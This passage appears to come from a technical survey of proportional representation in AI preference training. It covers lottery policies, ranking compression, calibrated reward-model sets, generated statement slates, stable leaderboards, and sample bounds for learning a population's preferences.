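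Kim and colleagues call this property population-bounded manipulability. Whatever a group reports, its favourite gets a probability of at most u/(u + 1 − w), where w is the group's true share and u is the favourite's limit under honest reports. This bound is exactly 45% in the example and never more than (1 + w)/2. Groups do best by naming their true favourite, so they can gain only by lying about the lower places. By comparison, *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a method that averages the preferences of two groups. Even with honest reports, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes. When both groups report strategically, the majority wins every dispute in every pure equilibrium, a stable outcome in which each group sticks to one report.

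Despite these theorems, near-duplicate responses can distort the method's probabilities, and language models produce many of them. Brandt describes an axiom called cloning-consistency, which requires that adding variants of one option leave the probabilities of the others unchanged. Random dictatorship satisfies this axiom, but this method does not. Suppose 40% of people prefer a response with emojis to ten nearly identical plain ones, and people are evenly split between any two of the plain ones. Each plain response has a limit of 0.5 and the emoji response has 0.4, so the emoji response gets 0.4/5.4, or about 7%. With ten emoji responses and one plain one, the emoji responses would together get 87%. A developer therefore has to group responses into kinds before using the method, and the grouping can affect the result more than the votes do.

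### Giving way to a majority winner

Many voting theorists consider it essential to choose a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. A rule that always does so is Condorcet-consistent, and Kim and colleagues show that no such rule can satisfy α-PPA for any positive α. The proof needs only two options. If 60% prefer plain text and 40% prefer emojis, plain text is the Condorcet winner and must get all the probability. Emojis then get none, so α must be zero.

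A developer can still choose a point between the two aims. Kim and colleagues add a parameter β, unrelated to the β used earlier for the strength of optimisation, and make each option's probability proportional to

u(y) · e^(βu(y)).

At β = 0 this is the original method. As β grows, probability moves towards the option with the highest limit. A Condorcet winner has more than half the votes in every contest, so its limit is above 0.5. Every other option loses to it, so their limits are below 0.5. In the emoji example, plain text gets 60% at β = 0, 65% at β = 1, 80% at β = 5 and 92% at β = 10. More options may require a higher β. If there are 20 options and the Condorcet winner has 60% support in its closest contest, a β of about 45 guarantees it a probability of 90%.

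Between the extremes, the policy can rank options differently from the majority. In an example from the same paper, 30% of people rank three options in the order x, y, z, 10% rank them y, z, x, 30% rank them z, x, y, and 30% rank them z, y, x. A majority of 60% prefers x to y, and three times as many people rank x first as rank y first. But x has only 30% support against z, while y has 40% support against both x and z, so the policy gives y more probability than x at every finite β.

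Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022) find a similar trade-off among rules under which nobody can gain by lying. They look for rules that treat all voters and all options alike, and that give as much probability as possible to Condorcet winners and as little as possible to options that everyone likes less than some alternative. The only rules that qualify are mixtures of random dictatorship and a lottery that gives more probability to options with more majority wins.

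### Tests on films, colours and writing styles

Kim and colleagues first tested the method on film recommendations, using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and computed policies from them. The win rate is the probability that a person prefers the policy's film to one picked at random. RLHF reached a win rate of 0.78 and Nash learning from human feedback reached 0.77, both with a proportionality level of 0. As β increased, the new method's win rate rose from 0.60 to 0.78 and its proportionality level fell from 0.49 to 0.

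The limits averaged 0.19 per film, so Σu was about 3.8 and the guaranteed level was about 0.26. The measured level, 0.49, was nearly twice what a developer could have guaranteed from the comparisons. When a single group misreported its preferences, the probability of its favourite rose on average by 0.061 under RLHF, by 0.012 under Nash learning and by less than 0.001 under the new method at β = 1.

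The researchers applied the method to a language model by training it in two steps. The model first learned to estimate each response's limit by finding the rival that does best against it. It then learned to give responses the corresponding probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on three tasks and compared the method with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

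The colour task used 10,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 simulated people's rankings of ten colours, spread over ten versions of the question "What is your favorite color?". The other two tasks used 52,000 prompts and two simulated groups that made up 80% and 20% of the population. In the expertise task, one group wanted answers for an elementary school student and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student could follow. In the style task, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the responses for these two tasks and also classified the trained model's answers. Win rates compare the trained model with the model before fine-tuning.

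| Task | Measure | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Win rate | 0.616 | 0.688 | 0.696 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Colour | Level | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 0.761 | 0.761 | 0.763 | 0.764 | 0.770 |
| Expertise | Level | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 0.840 | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.848 |
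| Style | Level | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

The colour results show the expected trade-off. In the expertise task, the settings are all close together, and DPO has a higher level than the new method at β = 1. In the style task, DPO has a higher level than the new method at both β = 0.01 and β = 1, although DPO is not designed for proportionality. Kim and colleagues attribute the weaker trade-off in these two tasks to noise in GPT-4.1's classifications.

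The low absolute levels are a bigger problem than the comparison with DPO. In theory, the level with two groups should be 1 at β = 0, but it was 0.14 in the expertise task and 0.50 in the style task. If the smaller group was the one that fell short, it got its kind of answer about 3% and 10% of the time, instead of 20%. In the colour task, the level was 0.088, below the 0.1 that equal probabilities for all ten colours would have guaranteed. Training included a penalty for drifting from the original model, which may have preserved the answers that model already favoured. The guarantee has therefore been shown to hold in a table of 20 films, but not yet in a language model.

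A developer who already knows the shares can train on them directly. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to reproduce how Americans had answered multiple-choice survey questions. On questions it had not seen in training, the average distance between the model's answers and the public's fell from 0.22 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. But the model did worse on a test of general knowledge after training. Another version, trained on open-ended answers from the game show *Family Feud*, cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines.

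### A compromise nobody ranks first

Suppose half the population ranks three options A, C, B and the other half ranks them B, C, A. Everyone finds C acceptable, but random dictatorship never picks it because it is nobody's favourite. It picks A or B with equal probability, so each person gets their least preferred option half the time. The method of Kim and colleagues gives each option a probability of one third.

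C gets a third of the probability because every contest in this population is a 50/50 tie and, as shown earlier, such ties can't rule out that C is the favourite of half the population. The method has not detected that C is a compromise, so this result doesn't count in its favour. Raising β doesn't change the probabilities, since all the limits are equal.

The method does favour a compromise that wins its pairwise contests. Suppose four groups of equal size each have a different favourite, and everyone ranks C second. Then 75% of people prefer C to any given favourite. The method gives C a 43% probability and each favourite 14%, while random dictatorship still gives C zero.

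Whether C deserves any probability depends on how much people like it, which rankings don't show. In the example with two halves, let a person's favourite be worth 1 and their least preferred option 0. If C is worth 0.9 to everyone, random dictatorship gives people 0.5 on average, the proportional method gives 0.63, and always picking C gives 0.9. If C is worth only 0.1, the averages are 0.5, 0.37 and 0.1, respectively.

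*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) proposes two lotteries that use ratings to tell these cases apart. The Nash Lottery chooses the probabilities that maximize the sum of the logarithms of voters' expected ratings. Without a compromise, a 60/40 split gives probabilities of 60% and 40%. In the example with two halves, C wins for certain if everyone rates it above 0.5, and never wins if everyone rates it below 0.5.

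In their other lottery, MaxParC, a rating is a conditional promise to approve an option. A voter who gives an option 30 out of 100 will approve it if fewer than 30% of voters withhold their approval. The rule then draws one ballot at random and, from the options that voter approves, picks the one with the most approvals overall. If everyone rates C above zero, everyone approves it, and it wins unless everyone also approves another option.

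Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions. Average satisfaction, measured from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for their favourite, was about 67% under four common majoritarian rules, 61% under both of the new lotteries and 57% under random dictatorship. Much of the loss under random dictatorship therefore comes from ignoring compromises rather than from proportionality. To use either of the new lotteries, a developer would need each person to rate the same set of responses, because pooled comparisons would not be enough.

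### Whom a random answer represents

A policy that uses emojis 40% of the time uses them equally often with people who like them and people who don't. If each user's choice affects only that user's conversation, the model can ask, and everyone can have what they want. Proportional probabilities make more sense when people share the outcome, such as when many people learn about a public question from the same model.

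Slocum and colleagues give an example in which 55% of people think the best way to reduce income inequality is a higher minimum wage, 20% prefer education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A proportional policy would recommend lower taxes on the wealthy in one answer out of ten. Brandt points out that the probabilities in a lottery can also represent shares of something divisible, such as time. A model that answers the same question thousands of times comes close to dividing its answers this way, because about a tenth of them will recommend what the 10% prefer.

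Each reader, however, sees only one of these answers. Heitzig and Simmons stress that lotteries are fair on average over many decisions, and remark that few people would choose the head of a household by flipping a coin. By the same reasoning, random answers are easier to defend for frequent, minor questions than for a single piece of advice that someone will act on.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) treat a model's randomness as a form of compromise between people. They prove that a single model can match, exactly or as closely as desired, the expected benefit each person would get if someone were drawn at random and that person's ideal model were deployed. Even RLHF does this if each annotator always makes the same choice between the same responses and has the same weight on every prompt, and if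 the finished model picks between two responses with the probabilities it learned from the annotators' choices. Stronger optimisation breaks the last condition.

The proof adds up benefits prompt by prompt, so it does not cover preferences about combinations of answers. Suppose half the users want a tutor that is strict and thorough, and the other half want one that is relaxed and brief. A model that samples its tone and level of detail separately will be strict and brief, or relaxed and thorough, half the time. Each choice is proportional on its own, but neither group wants these combinations. The model would avoid this problem if it sampled one type of user per conversation and followed that type's preferences throughout.

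Giving answers in proportion to the population also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all of the achievable benefit when a small group cares intensely about something and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. In the earlier college grant example, if only 1% of students needed to hear about the grant, the model would mention it in one answer out of a hundred. The losses were limited in the four datasets they examined, but by their estimates of the preferences of 2,387 annotators from Community Alignment, random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than a coin flip between the two responses would have.

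For the question about inequality, a single reply that lists all four positions, like the slates described earlier, would avoid the lottery.

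## Small sets of reward models, statements or systems that stand for many people

A reply that lists several positions, a set of reward models and a set of AI systems are all small sets that represent a large population. Each is a committee with k members, so proportionality axioms apply to it directly. Users can read the listed positions without further processing, but a set of reward models or systems needs another step to turn it into behaviour.

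In the earlier set of five reward models, two favour emojis and three favour plain text. If the models vote on every response, plain text always wins. If the developer trains one policy per reward model and draws one at random for each conversation, about 40% of conversations have emojis. If users choose a policy themselves, each user can have the style they prefer.

### Compressing many rankings into a few

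The problem is simplest when n annotators have all ranked the same responses and a developer wants to replace their n rankings with k. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, allow the k output rankings to be new ones that no annotator gave, and some of them may be identical. The paper defines three axioms, all based on the Hare quota n/k. Each must hold for every whole number t from 1 to k:

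- **Positional proportionality:** if at least t quotas of annotators place an option in their top ℓ, at least t output rankings must do so too, for every ℓ.
- **Pairwise proportionality:** if at least t quotas of annotators prefer one option to another, at least t output rankings must put it higher.
- **Proportionality for solid coalitions:** if at least t quotas of annotators have the same set of options on top, in any order, at least t output rankings must have that set on top.

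The axioms can conflict even in tiny cases. Suppose four annotators rank three options, two as abc, one as bca and one as cab, and the developer wants two rankings to represent them. A quota is then two annotators.

| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| acb, cba | holds | fails: b is never above c | fails: a and b are never the top two |
| bac, cab | fails: a is never first | holds | fails: a is never first |
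| abc, bac | fails: c is never in the top two | fails: c is never above a | holds |
| abc, cab | holds | holds | holds |

In the last row, both outputs are rankings that annotators gave, but choosing only from the annotators' rankings doesn't always satisfy the axioms. Halpern and colleagues construct an example with four rankings of six options in which no pair of those rankings satisfies any of the axioms.

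Positional proportionality is always possible if new rankings are allowed. The developer makes a table with one column for each of the k output rankings and one row per rank. They work out how often each option must appear in the first row, how many more times it must appear by the second row, and so on, then fill in the table in that order. The options always fit because the n annotators' top ℓ ranks contain only ℓ·n places, so at most ℓ·k appearances are due by row ℓ, and the first ℓ rows have ℓ·k cells.

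In the example, a must appear once in the first row, b and c must each appear once by the second row, and every option must appear twice in all. The filled table can have the rows (a, b), (c, b) and (a, c). The first column then reads a, c, a, which is not a ranking. Swapping the two entries within each of the second and third rows turns the columns into abc and bca. Swaps within a row don't change any option's rank, so the guarantee still holds.

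Hall's marriage theorem implies that suitable rearrangements within rows always exist. Any r rows have r·k cells, and no option appears more than k times, so those rows contain at least r different options. This meets the theorem's condition for picking a different option from every row. The picks form one ranking, and the same argument then applies to the remaining cells.

Proportionality for solid coalitions can always be satisfied too. The proof treats a ranking as a path that starts with no options and adds one at a time. Sending k/n units of flow along each of the n annotators' paths brings enough flow to every set that the axiom protects. A standard theorem about networks then allows the fractional flow to be replaced with k whole paths, and each path is an output ranking.

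### Why pairwise shares cannot always be kept

Pairwise proportionality cannot always be satisfied, though it seems like the natural axiom for preference training, which relies on comparisons. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any k of at least 2 and any n of at least k + 2, some set of n rankings has no pairwise proportional output.

The smallest case has four annotators and two output rankings. Both rankings must agree with any preference between two options that all four annotators share, and at least one must agree with any that only two or three share. The proof arranges 24 options in four rings of six, numbered 1 to 6 around each ring. In each ring, exactly two annotators prefer option 1 to option 2, two prefer option 3 to option 4, and two prefer option 5 to option 6. All four prefer option 2 to option 3, option 4 to option 5, and option 6 to option 1.

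No ranking can agree with all six of these preferences, because it would have to put option 1 above itself. So each output must agree with at least one of the three split preferences in every ring, because otherwise the other output would have to agree with all three, which is impossible.

The rings are also linked, because all four annotators prefer every even-numbered option in one ring to every odd-numbered option in the next, and the last ring links back to the first. An output that agrees with a split preference in every ring therefore ranks an odd option above an even one in the first ring, that even option above the odd one in the second ring's split preference, and so on, until it ranks the first odd option above itself. This is impossible, so no output can satisfy the axiom. The annotators' own rankings avoid the contradiction because each annotator rejects all the split preferences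 in a different ring.

Such patterns may be rare. An exhaustive search with four annotators, two outputs and up to seven options found no counterexample. Pairwise proportionality is always possible when the options lie on a line and each annotator's preference declines on both sides of a favourite. In that case, one output can satisfy all three axioms. Pairwise proportionality can always be satisfied if it is weakened by half, so that 2t quotas of annotators secure only t rankings. But this version guarantees almost nothing, because a developer can satisfy it without any data by using an arbitrary ranking for half of the outputs and its reverse for the rest.

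How much these guarantees benefit a user depends on how the developer uses the k rankings to choose a response. Suppose the developer draws one ranking at random and gives the response at the top. Positional proportionality and proportionality for solid coalitions both then guarantee that a response ranked first by t quotas of annotators appears with probability at least t/k. Pairwise proportionality does not, because it allows the rankings bac and cab even when half the annotators rank a first, and response a then never appears.

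Rounding down to whole quotas can leave a group with much less than its proportional share. With five rankings, a group of 39% of annotators who share a favourite is guaranteed only one of them, and the forty who were scattered over ten wordings are guaranteed none. Letting users choose a ranking has a different weakness, because an output ranking can mix positions from several people. In the example, the pair acb and cba satisfies positional proportionality, but neither ranking matches that of any of the four annotators.

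These results also concern a fixed list of responses that everyone has ranked in full. Halpern and colleagues leave open how to work with partial rankings and how to turn an output ranking into a reward model that can score new responses.

### Reward models that match the annotators' splits

Developers can instead train a set of reward models directly and ask for the pairwise shares to be right on average, not for every pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. For a prompt and two responses, let p* be the share of annotators who prefer the first response, and p̂ the total weight of the reward models that score it higher. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if

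E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses sampled from the starting model. On a 60/40 split, five equally weighted models that divide three to two have no error. A single model that always prefers plain text has an error of 0.4² = 0.16.

About 1/(4ε) reward models are enough to keep the average squared error to ε, however many annotators or responses there are. The proof uses one reward model for each of k annotators chosen at random. If a share p of the population prefers a response, the share among the k annotators has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The average squared error over all possible draws is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one draw has an error no larger than that average. By this bound, eight models can keep the average squared error to about 0.03, a typical error of 18 percentage points. With 25 models, the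 typical error falls to 10 points.

A developer can't follow the proof to build the set, because nobody knows any annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is also computationally hard, even for a single prompt where we know what share of annotators prefers each response in every pair. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who preferred each response, train the next on the remaining errors, adjust all the weights, and repeat.

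They tested this on four datasets, training up to eight reward models on each from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Dataset | Pairs of responses | Average number of judges per pair | Average share who sided with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 people | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 AI reward models | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 people | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 people | 84% |

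Sets of two to four reward models had a lower error on new prompts than is possible for any single model that always picks one response from each pair. The gains tapered off at around six models.

That comparison favors the set. A single Bradley–Terry model also gives probabilities, and it can put the chance of preferring plain text at exactly 60%. So beating a model that only predicts 0% or 100% doesn't show that predicting a split takes several models. The advantage of a set is that each member can represent a whole point of view, from which a developer can train a policy.

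The evidence that the trained models do this is modest. Their rankings of 100 responses to each of 50 prompts differed, though least on the Reddit data. But when the researchers illustrated the results with a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five models all ranked cautious, neutral responses highest, and these differed mainly in emphasis and length.

A calibrated set might also include a reward model with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer who accepts somewhat worse calibration can remove models that disagree with the population far more often than necessary. This is a doubtful benefit for proportional representation. Suppose 90% of annotators always prefer one kind of response and 10% always prefer the other. A model of the minority disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator 90% of the time, while a model of the majority does so 10% of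 the time, the lowest possible rate. Removing every model with more than five times that rate would remove the minority's only representative.

### From calibrated models to answers

Calibration needs several judgments of each pair but no annotator identifiers, so the same set of reward models can fit very different populations. This matters most when users choose a model for themselves. For example, five reward models, one per team, are perfectly calibrated for the rotating population described earlier, where five teams take turns being in the minority. They are also perfectly calibrated for the fixed population, where the same forty people are in the minority on all ten prompts, but each model agrees with those forty people on only four of the ten.

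A random draw keeps more of the guarantee. If there are two responses and each policy reliably gives the one its reward model prefers, the answers split in the same proportions as the reward models. Halpern and colleagues point out that the penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the policies less reliable. Suppose the starting model uses emojis half the time and each reward model scores its preferred response one point higher. With a penalty weight of 1, each policy gives its preferred response only 73% of the time, so a draw that picks an emoji-preferring policy 40% of the time produces emojis in 45% of answers. With a weight of 0.1, the figure is 40%. Strong optimisation therefore makes the outcome more proportional here, although it removes the minority's preferred response when there is only one reward model.

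With more than two responses, even a perfect draw can misrepresent people. Each policy gives its own favourite response, and pooled comparisons can guarantee only so much about favourites. The earlier limit of 2/M also applies to calibrated sets. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that matching first choices would require richer data, such as rankings or choices of the best response from a larger set.

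### Slates of generated statements

A slate of statements needs no vote or draw, because everyone can read all of it. The difficulty is finding the statements. A slate chosen only from what participants wrote may miss a wording that many of them would accept. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, therefore treat every possible statement as a candidate and use a language model to search among them.

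Each of n people rates statements by how well they capture that person's view. The guarantee is balanced justified representation (BJR). A slate of k statements satisfies BJR if people can be assigned to its statements, n/k to each (rounded up or down), so that no group has a valid complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint if, for some rating level, all its members rate the same statement at that level or higher and rate their assigned statements below that level.

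The balance requirement makes the axiom sensitive to the size of each group. Suppose sixty people accept only statements of type a, forty accept only type b, and the slate has five places. Basic justified representation allows four a's and one b. Under BJR, only twenty people can be assigned to the b, so the other twenty who accept only b are assigned to an a. That group is large enough to be entitled to a statement it accepts, so the slate needs a second b.

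The method for finding such a slate relies on two kinds of query to a language model. A discriminative query predicts how a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query asks for a new statement that some number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible. With 100 people and five places, the process works as follows:

1. Generate the statement whose twentieth-highest rating among the remaining people is as high as possible.
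2. Assign it to the twenty people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until the slate has five statements.

If every query is answered perfectly, the result satisfies BJR, for much the same reason that the greedy rule satisfies JR. Suppose a group of twenty or more had a valid complaint. Just before the process set aside the first of its members, the whole group remained, so there was a statement that twenty remaining people would rate at the required level. The process must therefore have chosen a statement that all twenty people who received it, including that first member, would rate at least that highly, so that member has no complaint.

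Real language models make mistakes. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict how people would rate statements it had not seen them rate. Its average error was 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 6. When two true ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who could agree, so the researchers used a clustering method to find groups and left only the writing to GPT-4o.

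In August 2024 they tried the process on abortion policy. One hundred US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and by voting behaviour in the 2020 presidential election, described their views in writing. The process turned these into five statements. Three were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

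A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned twenty people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". As a baseline, GPT-4o wrote five statements from a single prompt containing everyone's answers. These scored almost as well, with 78 people choosing the top two categories and three choosing a rating below "well".

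The researchers also tested each slate by checking whether at least twenty people shared a complaint against it, using the statements on the other slate as alternatives. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the researchers' slate and nine for the baseline, so neither slate failed. The test covered only five rival statements per slate, out of all those that could be written. The pilot is good evidence that five statements can represent most people well on a familiar topic, but weaker evidence that the voting process achieved this.

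For important decisions, Fish and colleagues propose a stricter check that uses real ratings instead of predictions. Participants rate one another's statements along with the slate, and adopt the slate only if none of those statements reveals a valid complaint.

### A word budget and imperfect predictions

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. Each person controls an equal share of the words, and a group can claim a statement if its members' shares add up to at least its length. If nine people in ten hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, the majority gets nine tenths of the words, whereas two statements of equal length would misrepresent how common each opinion is.

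The follow-up also proves a weaker guarantee for when queries are answered imperfectly. Suppose predicted ratings are off by at most one level, and each generated statement has at least 80% of the support that the best possible statement would have. A slightly more thorough version of the process then rules out complaints from groups that are at least 25% larger than originally required and whose assigned statements fall short by more than two levels. No process that relies on equally inaccurate predictions can improve on the two levels. But the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error, while the 0.93 figure from the abortion study is an average, so some errors were larger.

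Boehmer and colleagues tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The slates were limited to about 160 words. In a separate prompt, GPT-4o, rather than the people themselves, rated from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement fitted them. PROSE averaged between 3.39 and 3.87 across the datasets, and four simpler methods averaged between 2.54 and 3.28. On reviews of an obesity drug, though, PROSE's lead over two of the four methods could have been due to chance.

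To test proportionality, the researchers drew 100 statements that PROSE had generated while producing its slates and checked whether each one gave any group a valid complaint. Between 5% and 19% of the statements supported a complaint against PROSE's slates, compared with 13% to 68% for the other methods. Since a single valid complaint breaks the axiom, PROSE's slates failed it by these ratings.

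A slate keeps whatever guarantee it has as long as people see the whole slate. If a product shows each reader one statement, drawing it at random still works, because the original method gives each statement a group of people of equal size. With a word budget, longer statements would need a proportionally higher chance of being drawn. A developer might instead put all the statements into a model's instructions and let it write its own answer. The theorems don't cover that use, because they don't limit how the model combines conflicting statements.

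### Leaderboards that are stable at every depth

People choosing an AI system often try the top few on a leaderboard and keep the one they like best, but how many they try varies. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore require local stability at every cut-off. For each k and each system outside the top k, the share of users who prefer that system to all of the top k must be at most γ/k. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary local stability, which is impossible for some populations, so they aim for a guarantee with a somewhat larger constant.

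Their method for choosing a single committee, called iterated rounding, adapts an algorithm that needed everyone's full ranking. It starts with a stable lottery, which is a random way of drawing committees. For any system a, the chance that a random user prefers a to everything in a randomly drawn committee is at most about one divided by the committee's size. Such lotteries exist even when no single committee is stable. The method then repeats these steps:

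1. Compute a stable lottery for the users who are not yet satisfied. The first lottery uses committees with half of the k places, the next a quarter, then an eighth, and so on.
2. Pick one committee from the lottery and add it to the final set. A user is satisfied if this committee suits them at least as well as a quarter of the lottery's committees do. Some committee always leaves at most a quarter of the users unsatisfied.
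3. Continue with the users who remain.

The constant is about 16. Users who are satisfied in the first round but prefer an excluded system *a* to the chosen committee must also prefer *a* to at least a quarter of the lottery's committees. Each committee in the lottery has k/2 places, so the lottery's stability limits these users to 4 × 2/k = 8/k of the population. The second round has half as many places but involves at most a quarter of the users, so it adds at most 4/k. Later rounds add 2/k, 1/k and so on, for a total of 16/k, plus a small allowance for sampling error.

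To get a full ranking, the method chooses committees of doubling size (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and lists their members one committee after another, leaving out repeats. For any k, the top k systems then include a whole committee of at least k/4 members, which raises the constant to about 64.

In practice, these constants give very weak guarantees. A limit of 16/k is above 100% for any committee with fewer than 16 members, and for a committee of 20 it allows 80% of users to prefer the same excluded system. For the full ranking, the limit has no effect unless the cut-off is above 64. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs in experiments.

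It also requires many comparisons from each user. The earlier figure of roughly k comparisons per person leaves out a factor that depends on the accuracy required. One simulated run chose five of 20 systems using comparisons from 18,540 users. The median user made 38 comparisons and the busiest made 98. Sorting all 20 systems takes at most 62, so some users would have made fewer comparisons by giving a complete ranking.

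### Tests on simulated LMArena users

Haghtalab and colleagues based their simulated users on LMArena's data. They took the 20 highest-scoring language models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking of the models to each category. Each simulated user belonged to one category and had a random variation of that category's ranking. A parameter φ controlled how much users in the same category differed, from 0.1 for close agreement to 0.9 for very little agreement.

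| Variation among users (φ) | Unstable cut-offs in the usual Bradley–Terry ranking | Unstable cut-offs in the new rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | top 4, top 5 | none |
| 0.5 | top 5 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The new rankings came from the method above and from a simpler variant that adds one system at a time for the users who are still unsatisfied. The variant has no proven guarantee but did slightly better. In example runs, the method above needed 39,080 users with a median of 24 comparisons each, and the variant needed 74,150 users with a median of five.

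The category rankings explain where the usual ranking failed. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the two largest categories, which made up 30% of users. At φ = 0.1, about nine in ten users in those categories, or 27% of all users, ranked it first. The usual ranking put it sixth, so its top three, top four and top five all left the model out. A group of 27% is too small to object to a top three, where the limit is 33%, but large enough to object to a top four, where it is 25%, or a top five, where it is 20%.

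The same example shows why such a violation may matter little. The final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first on the leaderboard, so the dissatisfied users could already choose a model closely related to their favourite. Local stability counts how many people would prefer another system, but doesn't measure how strongly they prefer it. The simulation also treats differences between kinds of prompt as differences between people.

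The usual ranking by Bradley–Terry score did worse in a second experiment with more sharply divided populations. For each k, the researchers created k equally large groups with random, unrelated tastes in 20 systems. When users stayed close to their group's ranking, the k systems with the highest scores were an unstable committee for many values of k. Iterated rounding gave stable committees throughout.

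Local stability fits only one of the three ways to turn a set into behaviour, letting users choose, because it assumes that people try all k systems and keep the best. If a company deploys only the top-ranked system, the limit is γ/1, which permits any outcome. If it sends each user to one of the top k at random, a large group can fall well short of its share. For example, if 60% of people prefer one kind of system and 40% prefer another, a set of five satisfies local stability even if only one system is the kind the 40% prefer. A random draw would then give them that kind 20% of the time. Haghtalab and colleagues leave guarantees that grow with a group's size to future work.

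## Representative social choice: learning a population's preferences from sampled judgments

A set of statements or reward models can be proportional for the annotators who supplied the judgments but not for anyone else. Most of a model's users were never annotators, and most of their prompts never appeared in a dataset. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, asks when a decision based on sampled people and sampled questions is also good for the whole population. Much of the answer comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when patterns in a sample hold more widely.

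### Sampling people and issues together

In Qiu's framework, an issue is a question with N possible outcomes, such as a prompt with N responses. There can be infinitely many issues. A profile ranks the outcomes of every issue. Each person has a profile, and the collective decision is also a profile.

| Part of the framework | Definition | In preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency distribution | a probability for each issue, expressing how much it matters | the mix of prompts in the dataset |
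| Population | a distribution over people's profiles | everyone whose preferences the model should reflect |
| Allowed profiles | the profiles that the collective decision can take | the rankings of responses that the model can learn |
| Sample | random pairs of an issue and one person's ranking on it | the preference dataset |
| Mechanism | a function that turns any sample into one allowed profile | the training procedure |

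Each pair in the sample comes from drawing an issue at random and then a person at random. The mechanism never receives anyone's whole profile.

The restriction to allowed profiles links the issues. A government that chooses one construction project for each province needs the projects to be compatible. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns about one prompt affects its answers to others.

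Real training data fit these definitions only loosely. Every pair should come from a new random person, but all the comparisons in the HH dataset came from just 115 people. The saliency distribution also determines both how often an issue enters the sample and how much it counts in the result. If 2% of the prompts in a dataset are medical, medical answers make up 2% of the objective, regardless of how much depends on them.

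### Overfitting and the VC dimension

Most preference data come from comparisons of two responses, so each issue is binary. For these issues, Qiu judges a profile by how often it agrees with people. A profile's sample agreement is the share of sampled judgments that match it. Its population agreement is the probability that it matches a random person's judgment on an issue drawn from the saliency distribution.

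Agreement with the sampled judgments can differ widely from agreement with the population. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts, one person judges each prompt, and the population splits 60 to 40 on all of them. If every profile is allowed, a mechanism can copy the 1,000 judgments and reach a sample agreement of 100%. Each copied judgment has a 60% chance of matching the majority, so the expected population agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 60% for siding with the majority on every prompt. The copied profile overfits, because it reflects who happened to judge which prompt.

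A mechanism can overfit less when the allowed profiles are less flexible. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility as the size of the largest set of issues on which the allowed profiles include every possible combination of answers. In the example, it is 1,000.

Intervals have a much smaller VC dimension. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) use them in *Probably Approximately Consensus* to model common ground on a line of opinions. Suppose the line runs from blunt replies to gentle ones, and an allowed profile accepts every reply within one interval and rejects the rest. For any two replies, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither, so all four combinations of answers are possible. With three replies, no interval contains the first and the third but not the second, so the VC dimension is 2. On 20 replies, intervals can produce only 211 of the 1,048,576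 combinations of answers.

### How many judgments are enough

Qiu's first theorem says how large a sample makes the two kinds of agreement nearly equal. Let d be the VC dimension of the allowed profiles, ε the largest acceptable difference and δ the acceptable chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ, sample agreement and population agreement differ by at most ε for every allowed profile at once, as long as the number of judgments is at least

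(c/ε²) · d · (ln d + ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)).

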